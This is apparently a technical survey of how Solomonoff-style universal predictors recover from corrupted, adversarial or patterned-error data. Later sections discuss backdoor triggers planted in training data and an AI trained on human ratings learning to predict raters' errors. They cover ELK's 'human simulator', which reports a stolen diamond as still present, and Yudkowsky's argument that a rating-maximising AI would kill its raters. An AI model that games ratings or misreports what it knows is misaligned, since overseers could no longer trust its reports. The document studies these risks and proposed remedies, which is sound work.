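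From the definition, the learner's excess loss on a future y is exactly d(x) − d(xy), the amount by which the deficiency falls. Since the deficiency cannot end up below −K(μ), the excess is at most K(μ) + d(x). This simple argument leaves open the possibility that the learner will give back its whole advantage, which in the example is 1,000 bits. Chernov and colleagues prove that it gives back far less:

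log₂ (μ(y|x) / M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ) + K(⌈d(x)⌉) + a constant.

The brackets mean that d(x) is rounded up. For 1,000 false heads, the term K(⌈d(x)⌉) is at most about 20 bits.

The proof uses the set of strings to which M gives more than 2^d times the probability that μ does. Together, these strings have probability less than 2^(−d) under μ, so multiplying μ's probabilities by 2^d on them and all their continuations keeps the total at most 1. A program for this boosted source needs only μ and d, so M dominates it with weight about 2^(−K(μ) − K(d)). The factor 2^d then cancels the deficiency of the past.

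This bound is better than the length bound when a long record is mostly uncorrupted. Suppose a fault replaces 100 consecutive results with heads in a record of a million fair tosses. The deficiency rises by at most about 140 bits, 100 for the lost results and 40 for their position. A number of that size has a K of at most about 14 bits, compared with 40 for the length of the record. But if μ(x) is zero, the deficiency is infinite and the bound is useless. This happens when a deterministic source has even one flip in its past, so only the length bound helps in that case.

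Chernov and colleagues show that the result would be false if K(μ|x) replaced K(μ) here too, so that an informative past counted in the learner's favour. Their counterexample is a source that prints l zeros and then ones for ever. After the l zeros, the past x is perfectly typical, so the deficiency is close to zero. A short program can compute the source from x by counting the zeros and then switching to ones. Both terms are therefore constants, yet M gives the first 1 a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)) and loses about K(l) bits.

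The short program works only because its input marks where x ends. A learner reads the stream one symbol at a time, and at each earlier step the same program would have predicted an immediate switch to ones. Chernov and colleagues therefore define a monotone version of K(μ|x), in which the program must compute the same source from x and from every continuation of x. The deficiency bound holds when this version replaces K(μ).

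The new bound can be considerably tighter than the length bound. For example, suppose a source repeats a block of n zeros followed by a single 1. Once the first 1 has appeared, a program can determine n from the past without knowing where the past ends. After one block, the length bound still allows K(n) bits of further loss, whereas the new bound allows only K(K(n)). If n is a million, these are at most about 40 and 11 bits.

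Later work has disproved two conjectures in the 2007 paper. The first was that the paper's two definitions of monotone complexity agree up to a constant. Andreev and colleagues proved that they do not, but the deficiency bound still holds because its proof uses the smaller complexity. The second was that the expected future error tends to zero along every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that no version of M converges on all such sequences, settling a question that the 2007 work on semimeasures had left open. If the expected future error did tend to zero along a sequence, the gap at the next step would too, so the conjecture is false. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such failures have probability zero when μ produces the data.

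### Learners with too few hypotheses

A simpler bound holds for any mixture. Its expected future excess loss is at most minus the logarithm of the weight the true source still has after the past x. For M, this is K(μ) + d(x) bits, or about 1,000 bits after 1,000 false heads. By then the fair coin has lost nearly all its weight, and M recovers through a different source that prints 1,000 heads and then tosses a fair coin. Hutter reports that no one knows a comparable bound on this kind of recovery for mixtures in general. A learner without such hybrid sources may have only the true source's remaining weight to rely on.

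If all the learner's hypotheses are deterministic rules without exceptions, that weight can be zero. Consider a learner whose rules are all the sequences that repeat a block of at most eight symbols, and give it the earlier example, 0101011101010101. The misplaced 1 at the seventh symbol eliminates the alternating rule. After the eighth symbol, only the rule that repeats 01010111 remains, and it fails at the fifteenth. No rule is left to predict any later symbol, however long the source keeps alternating.

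*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes the same failure in the Halving Algorithm, which predicts by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. If one of N rules is perfect, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, but if none is, it eventually eliminates them all.

The coin-flip definition of M also mixes deterministic programs, so determinism is not itself the problem. M differs because its programs include rules with exceptions. *Binomial Weighting*, a short note on the Halving Algorithm, describes a repair on the same principle, which gives every classifier a set of virtual classifiers that occasionally disagree with it and takes the vote over those. The guarantee is weaker than one would like, since it allows at least twice as many errors as the best original classifier makes.

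Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to multiply a rule's weight by a fixed factor whenever it is wrong, so that no single error can eliminate it. This protects the learner better against scattered errors than against a long stretch of junk. Suppose the factor is ½ and the learner applies it after every symbol. If the true rule is wrong on 1,000 junk symbols and a rival is right on all of them, the true rule's weight ends up 2^1000 times smaller. If the rival is then wrong on every clean symbol, the learner will still follow it for about 1,000 wrong guesses. Littlestone and Warmuth also analyse a version in which weights never fall below a floor. A change of target then adds only on the order of log N mistakes, where N is the number of rules, but the bound also multiplies the mistakes of the best rule in each stretch by a constant.

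### A coin learner shown false heads

A learner can also recover very slowly even when the true source is among its hypotheses. After h heads in n tosses of a coin, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. This is the forecast of a mixture that starts with equal weight on every possible bias. Suppose a learner using this rule reads m false heads, followed by fair tosses.

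After n fair tosses, h of them heads, the rule gives heads a probability of (m + h + 1)/(m + n + 2). Its distance from one half is

(m + 2h − n) / (2(m + n + 2)).

For fair tosses, 2h − n has mean zero and variance n. The expected squared gap, counted on both symbols, is therefore

(m² + n) / (2(m + n + 2)²).

The part with m² is due to the false heads. Its sum over all future tosses is

(m²/2) · Σ 1/(m + n + 2)², with n running from 0 upwards,

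which is close to (m²/2) · 1/(m + 1.5), or about m/2. For m = 1,000 the total is about 500. The part with n grows like half the natural logarithm of the number of tosses. It is the usual cost of estimating an unknown bias, and comes to only about 3 in the first million fair tosses.

Half of the 500 falls within the first 1,000 fair tosses, and after those tosses the learner still gives heads a probability of about ¾. Its total excess log loss from the false heads is about 1,000 bits, which is nearly the whole deficiency of its past. For the universal predictor, K(1,000) is at most about 20 bits, so its squared error is at most about 20 ln 2, or roughly 14, plus constants.

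| False heads | Squared error under Laplace's rule | Limit for the universal predictor, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 49 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 28 |

(The middle column leaves out the usual cost of estimating the bias.)

Laplace's rule depends only on the number of heads, so 1,000 heads at the start have the same effect as 1,000 extra heads scattered through the record. Adding a hypothesis for long runs doesn't help. Hutter considers a learner that puts half its initial weight on a coin that always lands heads. After 1,000 heads, this learner gives tails a probability of about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under Laplace's rule, so it loses 20 bits instead of 10 on the first true tail. After that, its forecasts are identical to those of Laplace's rule, and it still has no hypothesis under which the coin changes.

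The universal predictor's advantage appears only when the run of false heads is long. For ten false heads, the two figures are nearly equal even before counting the constants, which depend on the universal computer and could easily be larger than 14. The limit also applies only to M itself. Li and Teng show that a predictor that closely approximates M on average can still do very badly after a rare beginning.

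## Streams that are partly arbitrary or chosen by an opponent

The recovery bounds hold only if the corruption stops. In many streams, arbitrary material keeps arriving forever, mixed with symbols that follow a rule. For example, a learner might see pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by the code of the letter. A fairly simple rule may determine the code from the picture, but the pictures need not come from any computable source. The simplest stream of this kind repeats every bit, as in 00111100, where the bits in odd positions are arbitrary and each bit in an even position copies the one before it.

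If coin tosses choose the odd bits, the whole stream has a computable source and the K(μ) ln 2 bound applies. If no computable process chooses them, there is no μ to put into the bound. Dominance still allows a comparison with a source ν that tosses a coin for each odd bit and then copies it. On 2N bits ν loses N bits, so M loses at most N + K(ν). But this limits only the total over both kinds of position. Whatever M saves on the odd bits, by predicting them better than a coin would, it can lose again on the copies, and an opponent who picks the odd bits can let it save there. (Calculations without a named author are again new.)

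### Learning the positions that follow a rule

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that the copies can still be learned. The rule for the copies is a program that always halts. It reads the past symbols and either predicts the next one correctly or abstains. Over the positions where it makes a prediction, the probability that M gives to the correct symbol tends to 1. So from some point on, a learner that predicts whichever symbol M gives the higher probability matches every prediction the rule makes, whatever the other symbols are.

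The theorem holds for the normalised version of M, which divides by M(x0) + M(x1) so that its forecasts add up to 1. The unnormalised version divides by M(x) and leaves some probability for programs that output nothing more after x.

The proof looks at the programs that break the rule. Suppose the past is x and the rule correctly names 0. A machine can watch the output of any program, check it against the rule and cut it off at the first violation. A program that prints x1 therefore yields a finite string with a definite end, and this makes it a description of x1 as a finished object. All such programs together have a weight of at most about 2^(−K(x1)), and changing the last symbol alters K by no more than a constant. So the error is at most a constant times

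2^(−K(x0)) / M(x0).

This is roughly the share of M's weight on x0 that belongs to programs that print exactly x0 and stop. It tends to zero along every infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues took this result from an unpublished proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of the proof, but obtained the result as a by-product of their own work.

Without normalisation the theorem fails, even for repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues fix a number n and build a string from the increasing approximations to M. They start from the empty string, and whenever the weight of one continuation passes 2^(−n), they append the other symbol. Each step discards more than 2^(−n) of weight, so the process ends at some string z, with at most 2^(−n) on either continuation. But z has a weight of at least about 2^(−K(n)), because a program containing n can run the process, print z and then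 output nothing more. For large n this is much greater than 2^(−n), so M puts nearly all its probability after z on there being no next symbol. Joining such strings, with n growing fast enough, and then doubling every bit gives a stream on which M's probability for the correct copy keeps dropping below 1 by a fixed amount.

This failure does little harm to a learner that only has to guess the next bit, because the probability of the wrong copy still tends to zero while the probability of the right one stays above some positive constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov believe that if M can be any semicomputable mixture-like function with the dominance property, the failure affects only some versions of M.

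Lattimore and colleagues left open two cases that matter for corrupted data. The proof fails for rules that may run for ever instead of abstaining, and it doesn't cover rules that hold only with some probability, such as labels with 1% random errors attached to arbitrary inputs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves convergence, with a finite expected squared error, for models that make predictions only at selected positions. However, its predictor is a different ideal learner that can consult an oracle about programs that use the same oracle.

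### Convergence at unbounded total cost

Lattimore and colleagues hoped that the errors at the rule-bound positions would add up to at most a multiple of the rule's description length. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum can be infinite. For some streams of repeated bits, the summed error over the first N symbols repeatedly reaches the order of log N / log log N as N grows. It never exceeds the order of (log N)² (log log N)².

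The sum of the errors, each raised to a power γ greater than 1, is always finite. For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, this sum is at most of order k^(2γ) · 2^(γk). With γ = 2, every wrong guess adds at least ¼, because the correct symbol had probability ½ or less, so the number of wrong guesses is also finite.

The answer depends on how the learner uses its forecasts. If it names the likelier copy, it eventually stops making mistakes, but if it guesses at random according to its probabilities, the expected number of mistakes is infinite, although they become increasingly rare. Ignoring its constant, log N / log log N is about 5 at a million symbols and 8 at a trillion.

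Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the infinite sum with sunrises. Each even bit is 0 if the sun rises that day, and a black box supplies the odd bits. If the learner sees only the even bits and the sun rises every day, it eventually gives a probability near 1 to the sun rising for ever. With certain black boxes, the learner's probability of a sunrise on the next day also tends to 1, but the product of these probabilities over all future days is zero, so the learner is certain that the sun will eventually fail to rise. They point out that no program can produce such a black-box sequence, and that any computable source has probability zero of producing one.

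The proof uses a game on the tree of all binary strings. Alice places weights on strings, totalling at most 1, and Bob sends a flow of at most 1 down the tree from the root. Both can increase these amounts but never reduce them. Alice's weight at a string represents the weight that M puts on breaking the pattern there, and Bob's flow represents a rival predictor that obeys the pattern. Alice wins if, along some path, the ratios of her weight to his flow, each raised to the power γ, add up to more than an agreed limit.

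If Bob knew all of Alice's moves in advance, he could keep the plain sum of ratios down to 1, but he has to commit early. Alice opens with ¼ on the string 0 and ¼ on 00. To keep the sum at 1, Bob must send at least ½ through 0. If he sends more, she puts ½ on the string 1, where he has less than ½ left to send. If he sends exactly ½, all of it has to go on to 00, and she puts ½ on 01. The sum along that path is then at least 5/4, even if he sends everything he has left to 01. By nesting such traps, Alice can make the plain sum exceed any limit.

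With γ above 1, Bob can win by limiting how many strings have large ratios. For each whole number i, he allows fewer than i(i+1)2^i strings on any path to have a ratio above 2^(−i), and adds just enough flow whenever a path reaches that quota. Strings with ratios near 2^(−i) then contribute about i² · 2^((1−γ)i) to the sum. The total over all i is finite for any γ above 1 but infinite at γ = 1, where each contribution is about i². The upper bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain rises steeply as γ approaches 1, from 268 at γ = 2 to about 57,000 at γ = 1.1.

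The game applies to M when Alice copies the growing approximations to M. Bob's replies then define a source that M includes with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the description length of the pattern. M's actual error is at most about 2^K times the ratio in the game, which is why the bound is exponential. The ordinary theorem uses the logarithm of this weight, which adds only K bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for general patterns.

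For classification, if a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit, the sum is at most of order k^(1+γ) (log k)^(2γ), whatever the inputs. Bob plays against all classifiers with short programs at once and, as in the Halving Algorithm, follows the label that most of the remaining classifiers give. A classifier that departs from the majority is left in a group at most half as large, so k groups are enough to cover all the classifiers. Bob needs to know only the program's approximate length, which removes the factor 2^K. The time limit lets him list the classifiers without waiting forever for one that never outputs a label. The method also requires the same positions to hold labels for every classifier, which is not true of general patterns.

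A simpler remedy is available when the learner knows which positions hold labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe in an appendix an online version of M that reads the inputs without predicting them. Its weights don't change while an input arrives, so a classifier that gets every label right never loses weight. The plain sum of the errors is then at most k ln 2 plus a constant, for any inputs.

| Program length k | General pattern, M | Classifier with time limit, M | Classifier, online version |
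|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 120,000 | 7 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^17 | 3 million | 14 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^68 | 2 billion | 69 |

(Limits on the sum of squared errors, without their constants, which may be large. Only the growth with k is meaningful.)

The table compares proven bounds, and M may do far better than its own. Still, the sunrise example shows that some of the difference is real. A learner that tries to predict arbitrary inputs can make errors on the labels that it would have avoided by taking the inputs as given.

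### An opponent who runs the predictor

The opponent has so far had to leave some positions alone, but an opponent could also write every symbol after reading the learner's forecast for it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such a construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for calculating how strongly evidence supports a prediction. No method meets both of Putnam's conditions for a universal method, which are that it should eventually detect every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable.

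At each step, the opponent computes the predictor's probabilities and writes the symbol with probability ½ or less, choosing 0 in a tie. Against Laplace's rule, the coin learner from the previous section, the stream begins as follows.

| Step | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Opponent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
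| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is the alternating sequence. Although this sequence is very simple, Laplace's rule loses 17.7 bits on its first sixteen symbols, more than the 16 bits lost by assigning each symbol probability 1/2.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help for long. Suppose the learner gives half its weight to the sequence 0101… and half to Laplace's rule. Its first forecast gives 0 a probability of ¾, so the opponent writes 1. This eliminates the new hypothesis, and the stream continues 0010101…. The learner would now need another hypothesis, for 10 followed by 0101…

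The same happens to every computable predictor p. If a program can compute p's probabilities only approximately, the opponent picks a symbol to which p gives probability below 0.51. The opponent's sequence is computable, since a program for it needs only p and a few instructions. M therefore learns the sequence, making at most K(p) plus a constant wrong guesses, while p loses at least about one bit on every symbol.

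The recipe also defines a sequence against M. M's forecasts do not converge on this sequence, because M never assigns the symbol that occurs a probability above ½. This is consistent with the convergence theorem only because no program can compute M's forecasts, so no program can generate the sequence.

Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's argument to show that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. If one could, it could also be made to write 1s until it saw that M's probability for another 1 exceeded ½, then write a 0, and repeat. Each wait would end, because a sequence that ended in an unbroken run of 1s would be computable and M would learn it. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s to which M gave less than ½, contradicting the theorem. The forecasts can be reached only in the limit, by approximations that may rise and fall with no sign of when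 they have settled.

Even against an opponent who knows its forecasts, M's log loss on n symbols is at most n bits plus a constant, because the fair coin is one of the sources in M. By always choosing the symbol with the lower forecast probability, the opponent makes M lose at least one bit per symbol. The excess over one bit therefore has a finite sum, so it tends to zero and M's forecasts approach ½. A learner that always guesses the more likely symbol will be wrong every time, apart from ties, but one that draws its guesses at random from M's probabilities will be right about half the time in the long run.

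Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of universal method. A universally reliable method does nearly as well as if it knew the true source, whatever that source is, while a universally optimal method does nearly as well as any other possible method on every sequence. His later survey tests M against both standards. M is reliable for computable sources, but so is a plain mixture of computable probability distributions, which doesn't need programs that stop producing output. M is optimal only relative to predictors derived from functions that a program can approximate from below, and he finds this an unnatural description of the methods people could use. He answers the suggestion that M is at least the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions by saying that one could equally say it fails both. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

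This seems right for any learner that someone could actually run. Such a learner must stop approximating M at some point, and if a program decides when, the learner is computable and Putnam's opponent can defeat it. But M's optimality still limits how well any computable predictor p can do on the sequence built to contradict M. M loses at least n bits on the first n symbols of that sequence, and it never loses more than K(p) bits beyond what p loses, up to a constant. So p loses at least n − K(p) bits, up to the same constant, and no program can do much better there than tossing a coin.

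### Choosing among typical sequences

An opponent may also be limited to sequences that look like output of the clean source. If that source is a fair coin, the opponent may choose any sequence that is Martin-Löf random for it, and so passes every computable test of randomness. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2004) shows that M fails on some of these sequences, as mentioned in the discussion of scattered flips.

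Their paper first strengthens the theorem that M's forecasts converge with probability one. It shows that the total error is very unlikely to be far above the limit on its average. They measure the error at each step by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared gaps between the square roots of M's probabilities and the true ones. The chance that the total exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For K(μ) = 100, the chance of a total above 90 is less than one in 30,000.

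The nth symbol of the exceptional sequence, α, is 0 if M gives the extended string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. The two continuations cannot both exceed that limit, so M never gives any beginning of α more probability than a fair coin does. By definition, α is then Martin-Löf random for the coin.

Next, Hutter and Muchnik build a source ν that spreads the coin's probability over all sequences that come before α in dictionary order. A program can approximate ν from below because its estimate of α only moves later in that order. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, any string with a 1 in place of that 0 comes after α, so ν gives the 0 probability 1. A blend of eight parts ν to one part M is still a universal mixture up to constant factors, and it gives the 0 a probability of at least ⅔. A 01 begins at about a quarter of the positions in a random sequence, so the forecast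 is off by at least ⅙ at those positions forever.

Hutter and Muchnik deliberately contaminated M, but Lattimore and Hutter's later result uses the same α and covers every M defined as a weighted sum of sources. In their shorter proof, silent programs again cause the failure by keeping the sum of M's probabilities for the two symbols a fixed amount below 1 at the 0s of α. A longer proof shows that the probability of the symbol that actually occurs doesn't settle at ½ either. They leave open whether a function that isn't such a sum could dominate all the sources and converge on every typical sequence. Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to any computable source that meets a boundedness condition.

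The threat from α is remote. An opponent limited to running programs could not write it, because finding it requires the ability to decide which programs halt. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every version of M converges on sequences that stay random even for a tester with that ability.

Hutter and Muchnik also found a predictor without this weakness. It is a mixture, W, that sets a source's probabilities to zero from length n onwards if its probabilities for strings of length n add up to 1 − 1/n or less. Sources that keep losing probability to the chance that the sequence stops eventually drop out, and W's forecasts converge on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a computable source. However, W has a weaker guarantee than M on ordinary data. If the true source is number k in the list of all sources, the upper bound on expected error grows in proportion to k for W, but only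 like the logarithm of k for M. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish any speed of convergence for W on individual random sequences.

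## When corruption has a pattern, the learner learns it

No program can write the sequence α, but many ordinary mistakes follow a simple rule. People and instruments tend to go wrong in the same way each time. A clerk who reads a smudged 7 as a 1 will probably do it again at the next smudge. A universal predictor learns such a habit as it learns any other regularity, and from then on it forecasts the clerk's mistakes. (Calculations without a named author are new here too.)

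As in the earlier example of the faulty recorder, the symbols alone do not show whether a regular exception comes from the recording or from the source. M learns to predict the exception either way, so if the recorder caused it, M is wrong about the source.

### Two explanations of the same errors

Let hypothesis A be the clean rule seen through a noisy channel. Hypothesis B is the clean rule plus an error rule that gives the position of every error. Suppose that B's program is s bits longer than A's, so that B starts with 2^(−s) times A's weight. Assume also that the clean rule is deterministic and that A's noise rate matches the observed share of errors. After n symbols with k errors, A has lost n·H(k/n) bits and B has lost nothing. B therefore has the greater weight once

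n · H(k/n) > s.

If s is 200 bits, about as much as a short line of computer code, and errors occur at 1% of positions, A loses 0.081 bits per symbol, so B overtakes it after about 2,500 symbols and 25 errors. Each further hundred symbols, including one error, multiplies B's advantage by about 270. Before B overtakes A, the learner treats the errors as noise and gives the clean symbol a probability near 0.99 at every step. Soon afterward, it expects an error wherever the rule places one.

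| Long-run result | Forecasts from A | Forecasts from B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the observed stream, bits per symbol | 0.081 | 0 |
| Wrong guesses about the observed symbol | 1 in 100 | none |
| Wrong guesses about the clean symbol | none | 1 in 100 |
| Squared error against the clean signal, per symbol | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The change improves the learner's forecasts of the observed stream but makes its squared error against the clean signal a hundred times larger. More data will not fix this. If the clean rule has 100 bits, B has 300, so M makes at most about 300 wrong guesses about the observed stream. A million symbols contain 10,000 errors, and at at least about 9,700 of them the learner predicts the observed symbol and so gets the clean one wrong. For random flips at the same rate, the limit found earlier was 109 wrong predictions of the clean symbol over an infinite run.

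B can overtake A even if the error rule is imperfect. Suppose the rule only marks 5% of positions as risky, and one in five of the symbols there is wrong. B then loses 0.036 bits per symbol instead of none, and it overtakes A after about 4,500 symbols and 45 errors. The learner's best guess is still the clean symbol, because errors are less likely than correct symbols even at the risky positions. Regular errors make this guess wrong only where they outnumber correct records.

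### More clean data can strengthen the evidence for the errors

If the number of patterned errors stays at ten, adding clean symbols increases B's advantage over A instead of drowning the errors out. A's noise rate falls as the clean data accumulates, so A assigns each error a lower probability.

| Symbols in all | Evidence for B from ten errors, in bits | Errors needed if s = 200 |
|---|---|---|
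| 1,000 | 81 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 114 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 147 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 181 | 12 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 280 | 8 |

Ten errors are too few to establish a 200-bit rule in a record of a million symbols, but they are enough in a record of four million. The effect is logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in the record's length adding about 33 bits.

This assumes that the error rule correctly predicts the absence of errors in the added data. If the rule is that every hundredth symbol is wrong, a clean symbol at one of those positions refutes it. A weaker version, in which errors are only more likely there, can still hold. Suppose m of the n symbols have some feature, and all k errors fall on those m. When k is much smaller than m, the weaker version's advantage over A is about k·log₂(n/m) bits. With ten errors in a million symbols, 1,000 of which have the feature, this is about 100 bits instead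 of 181. Adding clean data strengthens the evidence if the data lacks the feature, because n rises, but weakens it if the data has the feature, because m rises.

### A trigger that never occurs in clean data

An opponent can attach the errors to a trigger, a feature such as a rare word that appears only in corrupted examples. The error rule and the clean rule then agree on every clean example, so no clean example is evidence against the error rule.

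Suppose the trigger is a word of five letters, at 8 bits each, and that another 10 bits describe the answer the opponent wants after it. Assume that the learner takes its inputs as given and only predicts the answers, and that it has already settled on the clean rule. B then holds about 2^(−50) of the total weight. Since B predicts every answer correctly, the learner can lose at most about 50 more bits. It loses at least one bit each time it predicts the clean answer after the trigger, so it can make this mistake at most about 50 times. This limit depends only on the description length of the rule, so it is the same for a thousand clean examples as for a trillion. If B is compared with A alone, even fewer errors are enough, since three triggered errors in a million examples give 59 bits of evidence, more than the 50 needed to favor B.

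Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender cannot recognise a trigger as foreign without making assumptions about the clean data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered photographs looked plausible and had the right labels, but a classifier trained on the resulting collection leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in another picture. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. When a classifier was trained on the unaltered collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture could change its answer to "tennis ball". Their detection method assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one whose examples change the model most.

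Clean data can strengthen a trigger in trained networks as well, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The dataset also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

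The direction of the effect agrees with the calculation above, but the cause seems to be different. Two rules fit the first dataset: the digits 0 to 4 count as 7, or the patch means 7. The added images rule out the first rule. If the growing surprise of each error were the cause, any clean images without the patch should have helped, but adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the figure to 6.2%. Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a regression model in which clean examples of the same task separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task. A universal predictor would benefit from clean data in both ways, since it also discards hypotheses that the data contradict.

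### Human ratings as a corrupted record

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings of their answers. The ratings are the observed stream, and what the raters meant to reward is the clean signal. If raters err in regular ways, the comparison of A and B suggests that a strong enough learner will learn to predict their ratings, including the errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" and concludes that the explanation that best predicts the raters' answers also predicts their mistakes. He argues that an AI that learned this explanation perfectly and then maximised the ratings would kill the raters.

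*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, takes its answer from the model's internal representation of events. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would say. If a plan leads to the diamond being stolen while the cameras still show it in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

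People can only supply training answers for situations they can judge, and in those situations the two reporters agree unless a person makes a mistake. Each mistake favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. In the terms used above, the direct translator with some noise is A, the human simulator is B, and s is the difference in their lengths. But s may be negative here, because if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translating that representation could take a longer program than imitating a person. The human simulator would then start with the greater weight and could win even if the data contained no errors. Christiano and colleagues consider this the harder problem and leave data errors to an appendix.

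Even when s is positive, it can be small, because a learner can make use of one bias without a complete model of human psychology. Suppose that 5% of the ratings in a set are wrong, and that a bias that takes 1,000 bits to describe accounts for all the errors. The learner will adopt this description after about 3,500 ratings. A learner that already knows a lot about people may need far fewer than 1,000 extra bits to describe the bias.

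A forecaster that has learned this bias is wrong about the raters' real wishes in only 5% of cases, but the danger increases when a system searches for whatever the forecaster rates highest. Suppose one candidate answer in 1,000 has a flaw that raters reliably mistake for excellence, and such answers get the top rating. A system that picks the answer with the highest predicted rating from 10,000 candidates will find at least one of these flawed answers more than 99.99% of the time. Forecasts from A would give it no reason to prefer them.

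The argument also requires the errors to be regular, and there is reason to expect this where answers are hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors even under methods designed for supervising models more capable than the evaluators.

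Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for simple explanations cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make, even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Some absurd combinations of the two fit the behaviour perfectly. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, mistakes included. In a third, the person hates everything they do and always chooses the worst option.

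Each of these pairs takes only a few more bits than the behaviour itself, and no pair can take many fewer, because every pair has to reproduce the behaviour. A reasonable account of the person's wants and biases contains more information than the behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply.

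### Better labels

The inequality above implies that a learner whose prior favours the intended rule by s bits can tolerate only a few patterned errors. A margin of 200 bits allows seven errors in a billion labels. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar case, in which training needs a billion labels without a single error, and they think realistic levels of care and paranoia might achieve this.

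They also suggest ways to rely less on perfect labels. Training could penalise an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary human choices no longer favour the human simulator. A second AI could point out how a judgement might be mistaken, and the rater could then abstain. If a handful of labels determines which reporter training produces, developers could find the most influential ones and check or discard them. Checking seems safer, since a rare but true exception can have as much influence as an error.

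Trusted labels help most when they are marked so that the learner can recognize them. It can then learn the raters' habits for ordinary labels and the clean rule for marked ones, and developers can ask it to predict a marked label. The learner learns this difference only from marked labels on questions the raters would have gotten wrong. If it takes 20 bits to specify that marked labels lack the usual errors, about 20 such labels are enough. When the raters err 1% of the time, getting that many requires roughly 2,000 marked labels chosen at random. But for questions that no one can answer reliably, the marked labels equally support predicting the truth and predicting what the careful checkers would have believed.

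Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes to tolerate a small share of errors in unknown places. He considers a debate between two AI systems, Alice, who defends a claim, and Bob, who attacks it. Human answers settle the basic questions. Bob may overwrite the answers to a small fraction ε of these questions, but must choose which ones in advance. If both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

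The protocol depends on how one measures ε, the fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, all of which could fall within that fraction. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that more expensive human answers could sometimes serve as a check, and that otherwise one might raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little.

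### A prior that favours the intended rule

Giving the error rule a lower prior weight would barely slow the learner in picking up the errors. Suppose each source gets the weight 2^(−2K) instead of 2^(−K), so that B needs 400 bits of evidence against A instead of 200. M is among the sources in the new mixture, and a short program describes it. The new mixture therefore gives M a fixed weight, and its total log loss exceeds M's by at most a constant.

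This loophole exists because a single hypothesis can read the whole stream and learn from it. If every hypothesis has to label each example without seeing the other labels, a steeper penalty can keep A ahead of B. The penalty must then grow with the dataset, because the evidence for B grows too. It would also suppress true exceptions to the clean rule if they are as rare as the errors and take as many bits to describe.

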